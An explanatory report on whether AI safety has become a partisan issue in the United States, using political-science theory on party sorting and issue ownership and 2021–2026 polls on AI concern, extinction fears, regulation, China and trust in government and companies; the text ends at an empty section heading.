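# Is AI safety a partisan issue in the United States? Polls, votes and what they imply for AI scenarios

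## What would it mean for AI safety to be a partisan issue?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. The term covers both research on making AI systems reliable and controllable and laws that would require AI companies to take certain precautions. Much of the American debate is about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and catastrophic AI risk (the chance that advanced AI causes mass deaths, loss of human control or human extinction).

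An issue is partisan to the degree that knowing whether an American votes Democratic or Republican helps you guess their opinion on it. On abortion, for example, you can make a fair guess, but on some other issues a guess based on party would be little better than chance. This matters for AI safety because a law that half the country regards as the other party's project is hard to pass and may not survive the next change of government.

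### Sorting, polarization and the party gap

Suppose a pollster asks two hypothetical electorates, each with 60 Democrats and 40 Republicans, whether the government should test frontier AI models before companies release them. In both, 60 voters say yes, but in one electorate all 60 are Democrats, while in the other they come from both parties.

| | Democrats in favor | Republicans in favor | All voters in favor | Party gap |
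|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed electorate | 36 of 60 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60% | 0 points |
| Sorted electorate | 57 of 60 (95%) | 3 of 40 (7.5%) | 60% | 87.5 points |

The party gap is the share of Democrats giving an answer minus the share of Republicans giving it, in percentage points. The headline "60% support testing" would be accurate for both electorates, but a politician would behave very differently in each. A Republican candidate who backs testing would please most Republican primary voters in the mixed electorate but would disagree with 37 of the party's 40 voters in the sorted one.

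Real gaps usually fall somewhere in between, and the size of a gap doesn't show whether the parties are on opposite sides. A 20-point gap could mean that 80% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans favor a rule, which is a majority of both parties, or that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans do, which is a majority of only one.

In party sorting, people who hold one view on an issue end up mostly in one party. Polarization is the movement of opinion toward opposite ends, which can happen with or without sorting. Suppose that in the mixed electorate the 60 supporters of testing come to want a ban on new frontier models, while the 40 opponents come to want no AI rules at all. Opinion has polarized, but the party gap is still zero.

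The political scientist Fiorina makes the same distinction in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, using 300 imaginary voters: 100 Democrats (70 liberals and 30 conservatives), 100 moderate independents, and 100 Republicans (30 liberals and 70 conservatives). If the moderates all become liberals or conservatives and join a party, no moderates remain, but three in ten members of each party still disagree with the rest. If instead the conservative Democrats and the liberal Republicans switch parties, the views of the country as a whole stay the same, but the parties no longer overlap. Fiorina argues that the American public has mostly changed in the second way since the 1970s, whereas Congress has changed in both.

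Levendusky (2009), in *The Partisan Sort*, attributes voter sorting to party leaders. In the 1970s both parties had strong liberal and conservative factions. As leaders came to define their parties in more opposed terms, voters could see more clearly which views went with which party, and they brought the two into line, mostly by changing their views. Among people who sorted between two rounds of a survey in 1994 and 1996, 75% had changed their ideological label, 9% their party, and 16% both. The pattern has exceptions (Fiorina cites a study of abortion in which people more often switched parties than positions), but it is a reasonable default for AI. If party leaders took opposite stands on AI, many voters would probably change their opinion of it before they would leave their party. Political scientists use the term "elite cue" for a leader's signal to supporters about what people like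 them think on an issue.

The adjustment can be slow and incomplete. Fiorina's main case is abortion. Convention delegates of the two parties had begun to diverge on it even before the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Roe v. Wade*, but ordinary Democrats and Republicans separated only after 1992. In a long-running survey about six circumstances in which abortion might be legal, the average Democrat accepted about 4.5 after two decades of sorting, and the average Republican about 3.5. Fiorina reads the 2012 Democratic platform as accepting close to all six and the Republican platform as accepting close to none. He also finds more sorting among donors and activists than among people who only vote. So if politicians have already split on an issue, a poll showing that voters agree is weak evidence that they will still agree in ten years.

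Sorting causes problems even where the parties stay fairly close on substance. Mason (2015) found that when people's party and ideology line up, their political identities grow stronger, and they become more biased and angry than their disagreements on issues would explain. On a sorted issue, a voter may reject a proposal because of who made it.

### Why some issues divide the parties and most do not

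Most issues never become partisan the way abortion did. In *Issue Evolution*, Carmines and Stimson (1989) compare political issues to species competing for a scarce resource, public attention. Government raises far more questions than the public can follow, and almost none hold its attention for long. Some are too technical to catch on, and officials settle them with little guidance from voters. Others catch on and then fade.

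Some surviving issues become what the two authors call "organic extensions", new issues that are absorbed into an existing dispute between the parties. Their example is federal aid to education in the early 1960s, which set off much the same reactions as Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal had. A very few issues last long enough to transform the parties themselves. Race, the book's subject, is the leading American example.

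AI safety could plausibly go any of these ways. It might remain a technical matter for specialists and agencies. It might become an organic extension of the existing argument about regulation and free enterprise, with Democrats and Republicans taking their usual sides. It could also cut across party lines, since each party has members who distrust large technology companies and members who want American firms to build quickly.

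Carmines and Stimson give politicians a large role in selecting the issues that divide the parties. A winning party prefers to keep fighting over the issues that brought it to power, while a losing party looks for new ones that might split the winning party's voters. But they also emphasize chance. Many of the decisions that made race a party issue were close calls, and Carmines and Stimson think such outcomes are almost impossible to predict. This should lower confidence in any forecast that AI must become partisan, or that it cannot.

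### Shared goals and opposed goals

Parties can compete over an issue without wanting different outcomes. *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) distinguishes "position issues", on which the parties want different outcomes, from "valence issues", on which nearly everyone wants the same outcome and the parties argue over who can deliver it. Low crime is an example of such a shared goal.

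Egan's *Partisan Priorities* applies a similar test to American politics. He calls health care, taxes, crime, education and national security "consensus issues" because liberals and conservatives broadly share the ultimate goal, and he considers abortion, gay rights and guns divisive because the two sides share no such goal. He argues that only consensus issues lend themselves to issue ownership, voters' belief that one party handles an issue better than the other. Democrats have long had this advantage on health care, and Republicans on taxes.

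Egan tested whether voters credit a party with owning an issue because they like its policies, because conditions improve when it governs, or because it puts the issue first. He found support only for the last explanation. Parties earn ownership by spending money and passing laws on an issue year after year, even when the typical voter prefers the other party's policies. Lawmakers also respond less to shifts in public opinion on the issues their own party owns, because activists are most rigid on those issues.

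Scholars disagree about how durable and how useful issue ownership is. Egan finds that most of it has not changed since the 1970s, while Green and Jennings, using evidence from several countries, find that parties regularly gain and lose it. Wright, Clifford and Simas (2022) found that reminding Americans which party owns an issue matters only to independents, because partisans already think their own party is more competent.

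On this scheme, preventing an AI catastrophe looks like a consensus issue, because nobody campaigns for loss of human control. One party might still come to own the issue, but the parties would then be competing over a goal they share. Disagreement starts when that goal conflicts with another shared goal, such as staying ahead of China, because people who want both can vote differently depending on which they rank first. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk, and President Donald Trump's voters in particular prioritized keeping the lead.

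### One label for several concerns

"AI safety" also covers several concerns with different victims and different remedies. Besides catastrophic risk, the phrase includes, or is closely related to, American debates about chatbots that harm children, jobs lost to automation, deepfakes (fabricated video, images or audio of real people), and data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and use a great deal of electricity.

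In *The AI Factions* (2026), Kate Gage of the Higher Ground Institute points out that a campaign money tracker that sorts groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety" puts people who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI in the same column as people whose complaint is about who controls the technology. According to Gage, "safety" means extinction risk to one camp and bias and discrimination to another. In Trump's political movement it tends to mean protecting children, and technology investors on the right often hear it as a cover for rules that would entrench the largest companies.

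Agreement on one AI issue in a poll or vote is therefore weak evidence of agreement on another. Gage reports that three-quarters of Democrats and nearly two-thirds of Republicans oppose having a data center nearby. A voter can hold that view because of electricity bills without ever having thought about human extinction. People who share a concern can also disagree about remedies. Groups that agree on making companies answerable for harm to children disagree sharply about whether websites should have to check users' ages.

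### Fears, policies and politicians

AI safety can split along party lines in what the public fears, what policies the public wants, and what politicians do. Evidence from 2026 shows that these three are only loosely connected.

On fears, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans held that view in an October poll by AP-NORC, a research center that runs surveys with the Associated Press. That total alone, like the 60% in the invented electorates, doesn't show whether the parties differ. On policy, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July survey that found strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of AI developers.

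In the Senate, by contrast, it was still unclear in late September whether members of both parties would even introduce a joint bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Party conflict does not explain every such failure. *Democrat and Republican Politicians Are Both Terrified* (Wilkins, 2026) argues that both parties were avoiding a confrontation with the AI industry, although large majorities of their voters wanted one. If that is right, politicians in the two parties were behaving alike and differed mainly from the public.

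### How many votes, and from which party

For legislation, partisanship among politicians matters most, and the rules of Congress determine how much agreement between the parties a bill needs. An ordinary bill must win a majority in both the House of Representatives and the Senate, and then the president's signature. In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic known as the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. According to *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026), Democrats will hold 56 seats from January 2027. Even if every Democrat favored an AI bill, it would need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

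The 60-vote threshold is a Senate rule and does not come from the Constitution. PolitiFact traces the procedure for ending debate to 1917, when it required two-thirds of the senators voting; the Senate lowered the threshold in 1975. A simple majority could in effect override the rule, and some Democrats now want to. But Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) notes that Trump's veto could make even a sweeping reform ineffective until 2029, since overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

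Budget reconciliation, the main way around the filibuster, lets the Senate pass bills on taxes and spending by simple majority. Senators can strike out provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so money for an AI testing agency would fit more easily than a licensing system for frontier models. In 2025 a reconciliation bill included the proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, until the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

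The fight over the moratorium was about preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same matter. Supporters of preemption want one national standard instead of fifty sets of state rules. Opponents object that it would wipe out protections states have already passed, or that the federal government should not overrule the states. Because each side has something to trade, some bills combine preemption with safety rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one from June 2026 by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combined preemption with a legal duty of care for AI firms and a federal power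 to block unsafe models. Someone might vote against such a package because they want stricter AI rules or because they want none.

Treaties need the most votes, because the Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, which is 67 if all vote. A Senate divided strictly by party over AI could still fund a testing agency through reconciliation, if the president signed the bill. But the incoming Democratic majority would need eleven Republicans to approve a treaty limiting frontier AI.

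## Are Republicans and Democrats equally worried about AI?

Republicans and Democrats are equally worried on most poll questions about AI in ordinary life. Republicans used to be more worried, but Democrats had caught up by mid-2025. There is much less evidence on whether they are equally afraid of human extinction from AI, and it would be a mistake to assume that they are.

### From a Republican lead to a tie

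The best evidence over time comes from the Pew Research Center (2026), which has asked Americans nearly the same question six times since November 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% in the summer of 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

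The totals since 2023 look uneventful, but the parties were moving underneath them.

| More concerned than excited | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% | −14 points |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% | −13 points |
| June 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% | +1 point |

A negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer. The 2021 figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* (2022). The 2025 figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), which says that Republicans had been more concerned than Democrats since 2021.

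In 2025, the parties were also about even on the other answers. According to Mahoning Matters' *Divided Americans agree on one issue — AI — for the first time* (2025), 39% of each party felt equally concerned and excited, while 11% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats were mostly excited. The survey of 5,023 people had a margin of error of 1.6 points. For the gap between two parties of roughly equal size, the margin would be about 3 points, so the Democrats' one-point lead in concern is within it. The change from 2023 is far too large to be noise.

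Pew asked again in June 2026, and 52% of 3,488 adults were mostly concerned about AI. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, break that result down by age but not by party. Concern rose from 47% to 55% in a year among adults under 30 and fell from 52% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. The total stayed flat despite these shifts, so we can't assume that the parties are still exactly tied.

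In a YouGov (2026) poll conducted from May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said AI was advancing too quickly. Clear majorities of both parties held this view, with a gap of 5 points between them.

### Why the gap closed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and public concern about AI rose soon afterwards. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023) describes a 14-point rise in eight months. Concern grew by 16 points among people who had heard a lot about AI and by 19 among those who had heard a little. But this rise can't explain the convergence, because it was nearly the same in both parties, at 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats between 2021 and 2023.

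The gap closed over the next two years, as Republican concern fell by 9 points and Democratic concern rose by 5. A good explanation has to account for both changes.

The change of president is an obvious possible explanation. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was in office for the 2021 and 2023 surveys, and Donald Trump had returned by June 2025. People may worry less about a technology's direction when their own party is in charge of it. Another Pew series fits this idea. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2024 and 2026 Republicans became less doubtful of the government's ability to regulate AI, while Democrats became much more doubtful.

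The timing fits the theory less neatly. Nearly a year and a half of the period between the 2023 and 2025 surveys fell under Biden, and only about five months under Trump. Pew's national figure for concern slipped from 51% in August 2024 to 50% in June 2025. That is consistent with Democrats growing more worried after the election and Republicans less, but also with the parties converging earlier and changing little afterwards. Democratic concern had also been growing since 2021, so Trump's return can explain only part of that rise. The drop among Republicans is stronger evidence for the theory.

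A second possibility is that "AI" came to mean something else. Pew's 2021 survey also asked about the programs social media companies use to find false information, and Republicans were substantially more negative about them than Democrats were. If many Republicans associated AI with censorship, that would help explain why they were more worried at first. They might then have come to associate it with chatbots instead. But this change would have had to be slow, because the gap was still 13 points in Pew's 2023 survey, eight months after ChatGPT's release.

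Age probably contributed a little to the narrowing of the party gap. From 2023 to 2025, concern rose 5 points among adults under 30, stayed at 48% among those aged 30 to 49, and fell in both older groups. Democrats are younger on average. But even on the generous assumption that 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were under 50, the age trends would close only about one point of the 14-point gap.

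Some of the movement may have come from people joining and leaving both parties around the 2024 election, rather than from anyone changing their mind about AI. If the new Republicans were less worried than the old ones, the party's average level of concern would fall. This effect is probably also small. If one Republican in ten were new, and only 40% of the newcomers were mostly concerned, the share of Republicans who were mostly concerned would drop from 59% to about 57%.

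The change of president is therefore the most convincing of these explanations, though it isn't proven. If it is right, Republicans and Democrats were equally worried in 2025 partly because their opposite reactions to the change happened to bring them level, and those reactions could continue and separate the parties again.

### Risk to society and the speed of development

Other pollsters have found similar agreement with different questions. In *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence*, published in June 2026, Eom, Mackey and colleagues surveyed 2,519 adults online for the University of Wisconsin–Madison. They ran the survey on October 7–16, 2025, four months after Pew found a tie. They asked, "How risky do you think artificial intelligence will be for" society, the average American, and the respondent personally, with five answers from not risky at all to very risky, and asked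 a matching question about benefits.

| AI's effect on society | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least somewhat risky | 85.2% | 86.8% | 84.2% |
| One of the two highest risk answers | 48.7% | 49.5% | 47.0% |
| At least somewhat beneficial | 75.5% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
| One of the two highest benefit answers | 27.1% | 20.0% | 29.0% |

(The benefit rows follow the detailed tables. The written summary gives 84.2% for Republicans on benefits, which looks like the risk figure repeated by mistake.)

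The first row alone is weak evidence, because about 85% of respondents picked one of the top three answers, which leaves little room for the parties to differ. The second row is more persuasive, because only half the respondents chose the answers it covers and the party gap was still under 2 points. Age made a larger difference than party: 57.4% of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the two highest risk answers, compared with 44.1% of those 65 and over. Women were about 6 points more likely than men to do so.

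More recent polls also show wide agreement that AI is developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll that Scripps News reported on October 8, 2026, 64% of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said so, while only 8% said development was too slow. The poll came a few weeks after the president had begun his campaign against AI risk warnings. In February, when Gottfried and colleagues asked 5,119 adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace, 63% said too quickly.

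In several of these polls, more Americans are negative about AI than positive. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% a positive one. But when Eom and colleagues asked about using AI in science and technology, 45.4% agreed that it would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. The trend over time also depends on the question. Semafor reports that nearly four in ten adults told Gallup and Bentley University that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, after two years in which attitudes had been improving. Pew's total barely moved in those years, so its question alone would not have shown the recent decline in attitudes, and it could also miss a change in the party gap.

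### Fear of extinction

None of these questions mentions human extinction. People who worry about jobs or fake videos may consider talk of extinction absurd, and people who enjoy using a chatbot may still fear what future AI systems might do.

Pollsters who do ask about extinction get very different totals, depending on how strong a belief they ask about. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the Politico poll from the same month, which tested a somewhat stronger belief, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) tested a much stronger one. In its poll of 3,008 registered voters, from May 29 to June 3, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

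These numbers are compatible, since people can be concerned about a house fire without thinking one is likely. It would be wrong to report the 73% as the share of Americans who expect a catastrophe, or the 27% as the share who take the danger seriously.

The three totals don't show whether Republicans and Democrats differ. The closest available comparison is in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In its poll of September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. That 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is far larger than any since 2023 on the questions about daily life, society or speed.

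This gap may not be about extinction. Respondents could have taken "AI risks" to mean job losses as easily as losing control of AI. The poll also took place days after the president began his campaign, so the gap may reflect his message more than the question's wording. A fair test would ask the same people, in the same week, about both AI's effects on daily life and the risk of extinction. Until a pollster publishes such results by party, the finding that the parties are equally worried applies to AI's everyday effects and general risks, and only tentatively to catastrophic risk.

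### How a question can change the gap

Pew's answers show how people's worry about AI compares with their excitement, not how worried they are. Someone who is very worried and very excited belongs in the "equally" group, along with someone who feels a little of each. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* notes that in past years Democrats were more likely to choose "equally" or "more excited." So the 14-point Republican lead in 2021 may have come partly from Democratic enthusiasm, and doesn't prove that Democrats were less worried.

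Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll, asked about concern and excitement separately and also found more concern. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that of the 1,397 adults polled, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI and 35% were very or somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. The 80% is far above Pew's 52%, but the two polls don't contradict each other, since Pew has another 37% in the "equally" group.

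The party gap also depends on the cutoff used to count people as worried. If 90% of each party thought AI posed a serious risk, but only 60% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans called it very serious, a headline about "serious" risk would show no party gap, while one about "very serious" risk would show a 30-point gap.

Leaving out a "not sure" option can create a gap between the parties. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that for some AI questions the share choosing "not sure" reaches the high teens or low 20s when pollsters offer it. In Gottfried and colleagues' question about speed, it was 16%. Suppose 60% of each party says AI is moving too fast, while 10% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans are unsure. If the unsure had to choose, and split the same way as the rest of their party, "too fast" would rise to 67% among Democrats and 80% among Republicans,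 turning a tie into a 13-point Republican lead.

People also answer differently depending on whom they are thinking about. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.6% gave one of the two highest risk answers for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves. Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, a newsletter analysis, argues that people who think about AI in their daily lives are mostly positive, while those who consider its effects on society are much more skeptical. A question could therefore produce a partisan gap by itself if it led members of one party to think about their own lives and members of the other to think about society.

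Finally, pollsters differ in how they count independents. Many independents say, when asked, that they lean toward one of the parties. Pew counts these people with that party, but the Wisconsin and YouGov results list independents separately. Suppose YouGov's sample for the question on very serious risks was 35% Democratic, 35% Republican and 30% independent. If half the independents leaned toward each party and both halves gave the independents' average answer, counting them with the parties would shrink the gap from 24 points to about 17. Leaners probably resemble the party they lean toward, so the actual reduction would be smaller. Still, a Pew gap and a YouGov gap aren't directly comparable, even on identical questions.

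None of this undermines the tie between Republicans and Democrats in Pew's series. Pew introduced the question with a description of AI programs in 2021 and changed the wording slightly after that, but the 2023 and 2025 surveys used the same question and answer options. Wording matters most when someone treats a difference between two separate polls as a trend.

### A common worry but a low priority

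Few voters choose candidates because of AI. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named it as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters said AI would probably cause human extinction but didn't put it in their top two. They make up more than 90% of the voters who expect extinction.

Jain's conclusion that almost nobody seems very concerned may be too strong, because respondents could choose only two issues. A voter struggling with rent or medical bills might fear AI and still not choose it. Some may also doubt that any politician could do much about it. But probably not everyone who tells a pollster that extinction is likely has thought it through, and a belief that has so little effect on the rest of a person's politics may be quite easy to change.

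Widespread but shallow worry can split along party lines, because people have little reason to resist their party's view on an issue they never cared much about. In remarks about a recent survey, reported by ScienceBlog, Levendusky called concern about AI bipartisan and said "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". He thought either party could benefit if it persuaded people that it had the right approach. But most voters have no strong commitment on AI that would keep them from following their party if the two parties took opposite positions on how serious the danger is.

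## Do Republicans and Democrats want the same AI policies, and whom do they trust?

Most Republicans and most Democrats want the government to do more to regulate AI. They disagree about working with other countries, and they seem to disagree about how much to risk the American lead over China. Their levels of trust have also diverged since 2024, with Democrats losing confidence in both the government and AI companies, and Republicans gaining some in both.

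### More regulation

In October 2026 the University of Southern California (USC) surveyed 2,980 Americans about AI and data centers, and 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). The share was 86% among Democrats, 68% among Republicans, 72% among independents and others, and 73% among people who use AI every day.

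An 18-point gap is too large to be chance in a survey of this size. But if the parties were on opposite sides, many Republicans would be saying that the government regulates AI too much, and very few do. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, offered people a choice between "too little", "too much" and "about the right amount". Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives these answers for June and July:

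| Government regulation of AI so far | Too little | About right | Too much | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 80% | 12% | 8% | 1% |
| Republicans | 58% | 31% | 9% | 3% |

The parties differ by 22 points, and nearly all of the difference is over whether to increase regulation or keep the present amount. Fewer than one in ten people in either party think the government has gone too far. A Republican in Congress who voted for new AI rules would be doing what most Republican voters say they want, and most other Republican voters are content with the existing rules.

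The parties also weren't drifting apart in the first half of 2026. When Annenberg asked mostly the same people the same question in February and March, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said "too little". Both figures then rose slightly, though the overall increase of 2.5 points could be due to chance.

The question doesn't specify any rules, so someone who wants a law against deepfakes and someone who wants licenses for frontier AI can both answer "too little". It is also about the government's record, which in 2026 is largely the record of a Republican administration, so some Democrats may have been judging Trump rather than saying how much regulation they want.

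The Vanderbilt Unity Poll of March 2026 asked about regulation itself and found a gap in the other direction, with 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favor of regulating AI, according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). A 5-point gap could easily be chance in a poll of ordinary size. Still, it is odd that only 56% of Democrats favored regulation in the same month that 77% told Annenberg there was too little of it. Perhaps some Democrats wanted regulation in principle but not from this administration. Whatever the reason, the USC and Annenberg gaps probably overstate how much the parties differ on the rules themselves.

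Fox News avoided the problem by asking about goals. In its May poll of 1,002 registered voters, 80% said protecting the public interest should come first in AI regulation, and 19% said promoting innovation should (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Among Democrats, 83% chose protection, as did 82% of independents and 77% of Republicans. Support for protection differed much more by age than by party. It was 66% among voters under 30 and 88% among those 65 and over.

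Republican voters can turn against something their party's president favors, as they have with data centers. In Annenberg's two surveys, Republican opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 39% to 54% in about four months, while Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in September even Trump's strongest supporters opposed having one in their community, by 42% to 25%.

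### Polls by advocacy groups

Several of the most quoted polls on AI policy come from groups that want more regulation. These groups can choose how questions are worded and which results to publish, though that doesn't make their polls false. The most prominent is the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stronger federal oversight of advanced AI. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that in states with competitive Senate races, 81% of voters preferred "regulatory guardrails" on AI and 6% preferred no regulation.

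Rasmussen Reports, a polling company that pays for its own surveys, gave 1,074 likely voters a different choice in September 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, 64% said the government needs to regulate AI, while 26% said it needs to stay out of the way and let the free market decide. The two polls covered different voters, but wording probably explains much of the difference. Few people object to a "guardrail", because the word suggests preventing an accident, and "no regulation" is a harsher description of the opposing view than its supporters would choose. Rasmussen described that view with a reason its supporters might give, and about four times as many people chose it as in the other poll.

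But an advocacy group's poll doesn't always find more support than a neutral one. The AI Policy Institute also asked about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. According to the Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, 68% were in favor, including 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans. In late September, Quinnipiac University found much higher support, 86%, for independent safety standards, which Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) describes as a requirement that companies' models meet independent benchmarks. "Safety standards" may be as hard to oppose as "guardrails". The institute's question described a specific procedure that could delay a product, which gave people more to object to.

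The institute found a 12-point gap between the parties, which falls between Fox News's 6 points and USC's 18. So the finding that both parties want more regulation doesn't depend on advocacy polls, though support for vaguely described rules is probably lower than the totals advocates report.

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed people before asking for their views in its August 2025 AI questionnaire (Program for Public Consultation (2025)). It told them that some experts fear highly autonomous AI programs could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that other experts consider such fears exaggerated. Most people have never had such a briefing, so the answers are a poor measure of what the public thinks today. They are a better guide to what voters might think after a fair debate, though in a real campaign many voters will mostly hear their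 own side's arguments.

### Other countries and China

The parties disagree about whether to work with other countries on AI regulation. In the May Fox News poll, about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries, and about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Independents split evenly, and respondents overall split 51% to 49%. The party gap is roughly 20 points, about the same as in the USC survey, but here most Democrats and most Republicans are on opposite sides. A president who negotiated an international agreement on AI would start with most of one party in favor and most of the other against.

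This disagreement may have little to do with AI. Republican voters have been warier than Democrats of international commitments on several subjects, including climate change, and many see them as limits on American self-government. Balara's report gives no indication that the question named any countries or described an agreement, so some Republicans who want to act alone might accept a treaty that demonstrably bound China, and some Democrats who want to coordinate might have been thinking only of allies.

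Many Americans also fear that strict rules at home would let Chinese companies pull ahead. Poll results on what the public wants here differ widely, depending on how the questions describe the downsides of caution.

| Date | Cautious option | Other option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% for caution |
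| March 2026 | Strict regulations that might let countries like China become the world leader in AI | Let companies develop AI with limited regulation | 43% to 33% against strict regulation |

The December figures are from Fox News (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The March figures are from a survey of 1,000 registered voters by Scott Rasmussen, who is no longer connected with Rasmussen Reports (Napolitan News, 2026). Another 23% in that survey weren't sure.

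Both questions mention China, but only the March question links the cautious option to possibly losing the lead. Respondents in December could favor careful development and still hope for an American lead. The March question also uses the word "strict", and its alternative still includes some regulation, so the 43% don't all oppose regulation. Also in March, Rasmussen Reports found 61% in favor of regulation with a question that didn't mention China.

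Respondents to the September Politico poll that Goddard summarizes were also told the downside of caution, and they split, with Trump's voters in particular wanting to keep the lead. In the December poll, too, Republicans were more inclined than Democrats to push ahead, although majorities of all groups preferred caution. Support for caution therefore falls in both parties when people are told its downside, but probably more among Republicans than Democrats.

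Neither wording is neutral. Many supporters of regulation deny that it would make the United States lose its lead, or think that an agreement could bind both countries. To them, the March question assumes what its author should have to prove. Opponents can say that any question about slowing down that leaves out the loss of the lead describes a choice nobody will ever face. A poll can't settle which side is right about that loss, and what the public "really" wants depends partly on the answer.

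Fear of Chinese competition is fairly bipartisan. In Annenberg's first survey, 47% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on US competition with China, and hardly anyone in either party expected a positive one.

### Federal or state rules

Voters have weaker views about which level of government should make the rules. Annenberg asked in February and March whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead. Democrats chose the federal government by 57% to 15%, and Republicans by 47% to 15%. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to choose the states, although they are often the stronger defenders of states' rights. More than a third of Republicans and more than a quarter of Democrats weren't sure.

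Someone can want Washington to lead and still want states to be free to add protections, or to act while Congress doesn't, so this isn't evidence of support for preemption. The states also do better when a pollster offers more choices. In the December Fox News poll, 28% of voters thought the technology industry should oversee AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In May, when voters could give a great deal of responsibility to more than one body, 54% gave it to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Because opinions depend so much on the options listed, politicians have a lot of room to lead them.

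### Who trusts the government and the companies

The parties differ more sharply on whether the government can regulate AI well. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares answers from 2024 and February 2026.

| Not too much or no confidence in | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively, 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% | −16 points |
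| US government to regulate AI effectively, 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% | +13 points |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% | −1 point |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% | +12 points |

Most of the parties' reversal on the government doesn't show in the totals. Overall distrust of the companies stayed at 59% while a 12-point gap opened between the parties.

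Even so, majorities of both parties doubted both the government and the companies in 2026. Distrust was even stronger in USC's October poll on data centers, in which 71% of Americans didn't trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest and 59% didn't trust the national government at all. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin note that most Republicans shared the distrust of the companies.

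A Democrat can want more regulation and still doubt that the government can do it well, but this combination makes lawmaking harder. A law that creates an AI regulator gives power to whoever is president. Democrats may not want to give that power to Trump, and Republicans may hesitate when they expect the next president to be a Democrat. Both might find it easier to accept rules that leave officials little discretion or that rely on independent testers.

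### AI or the president?

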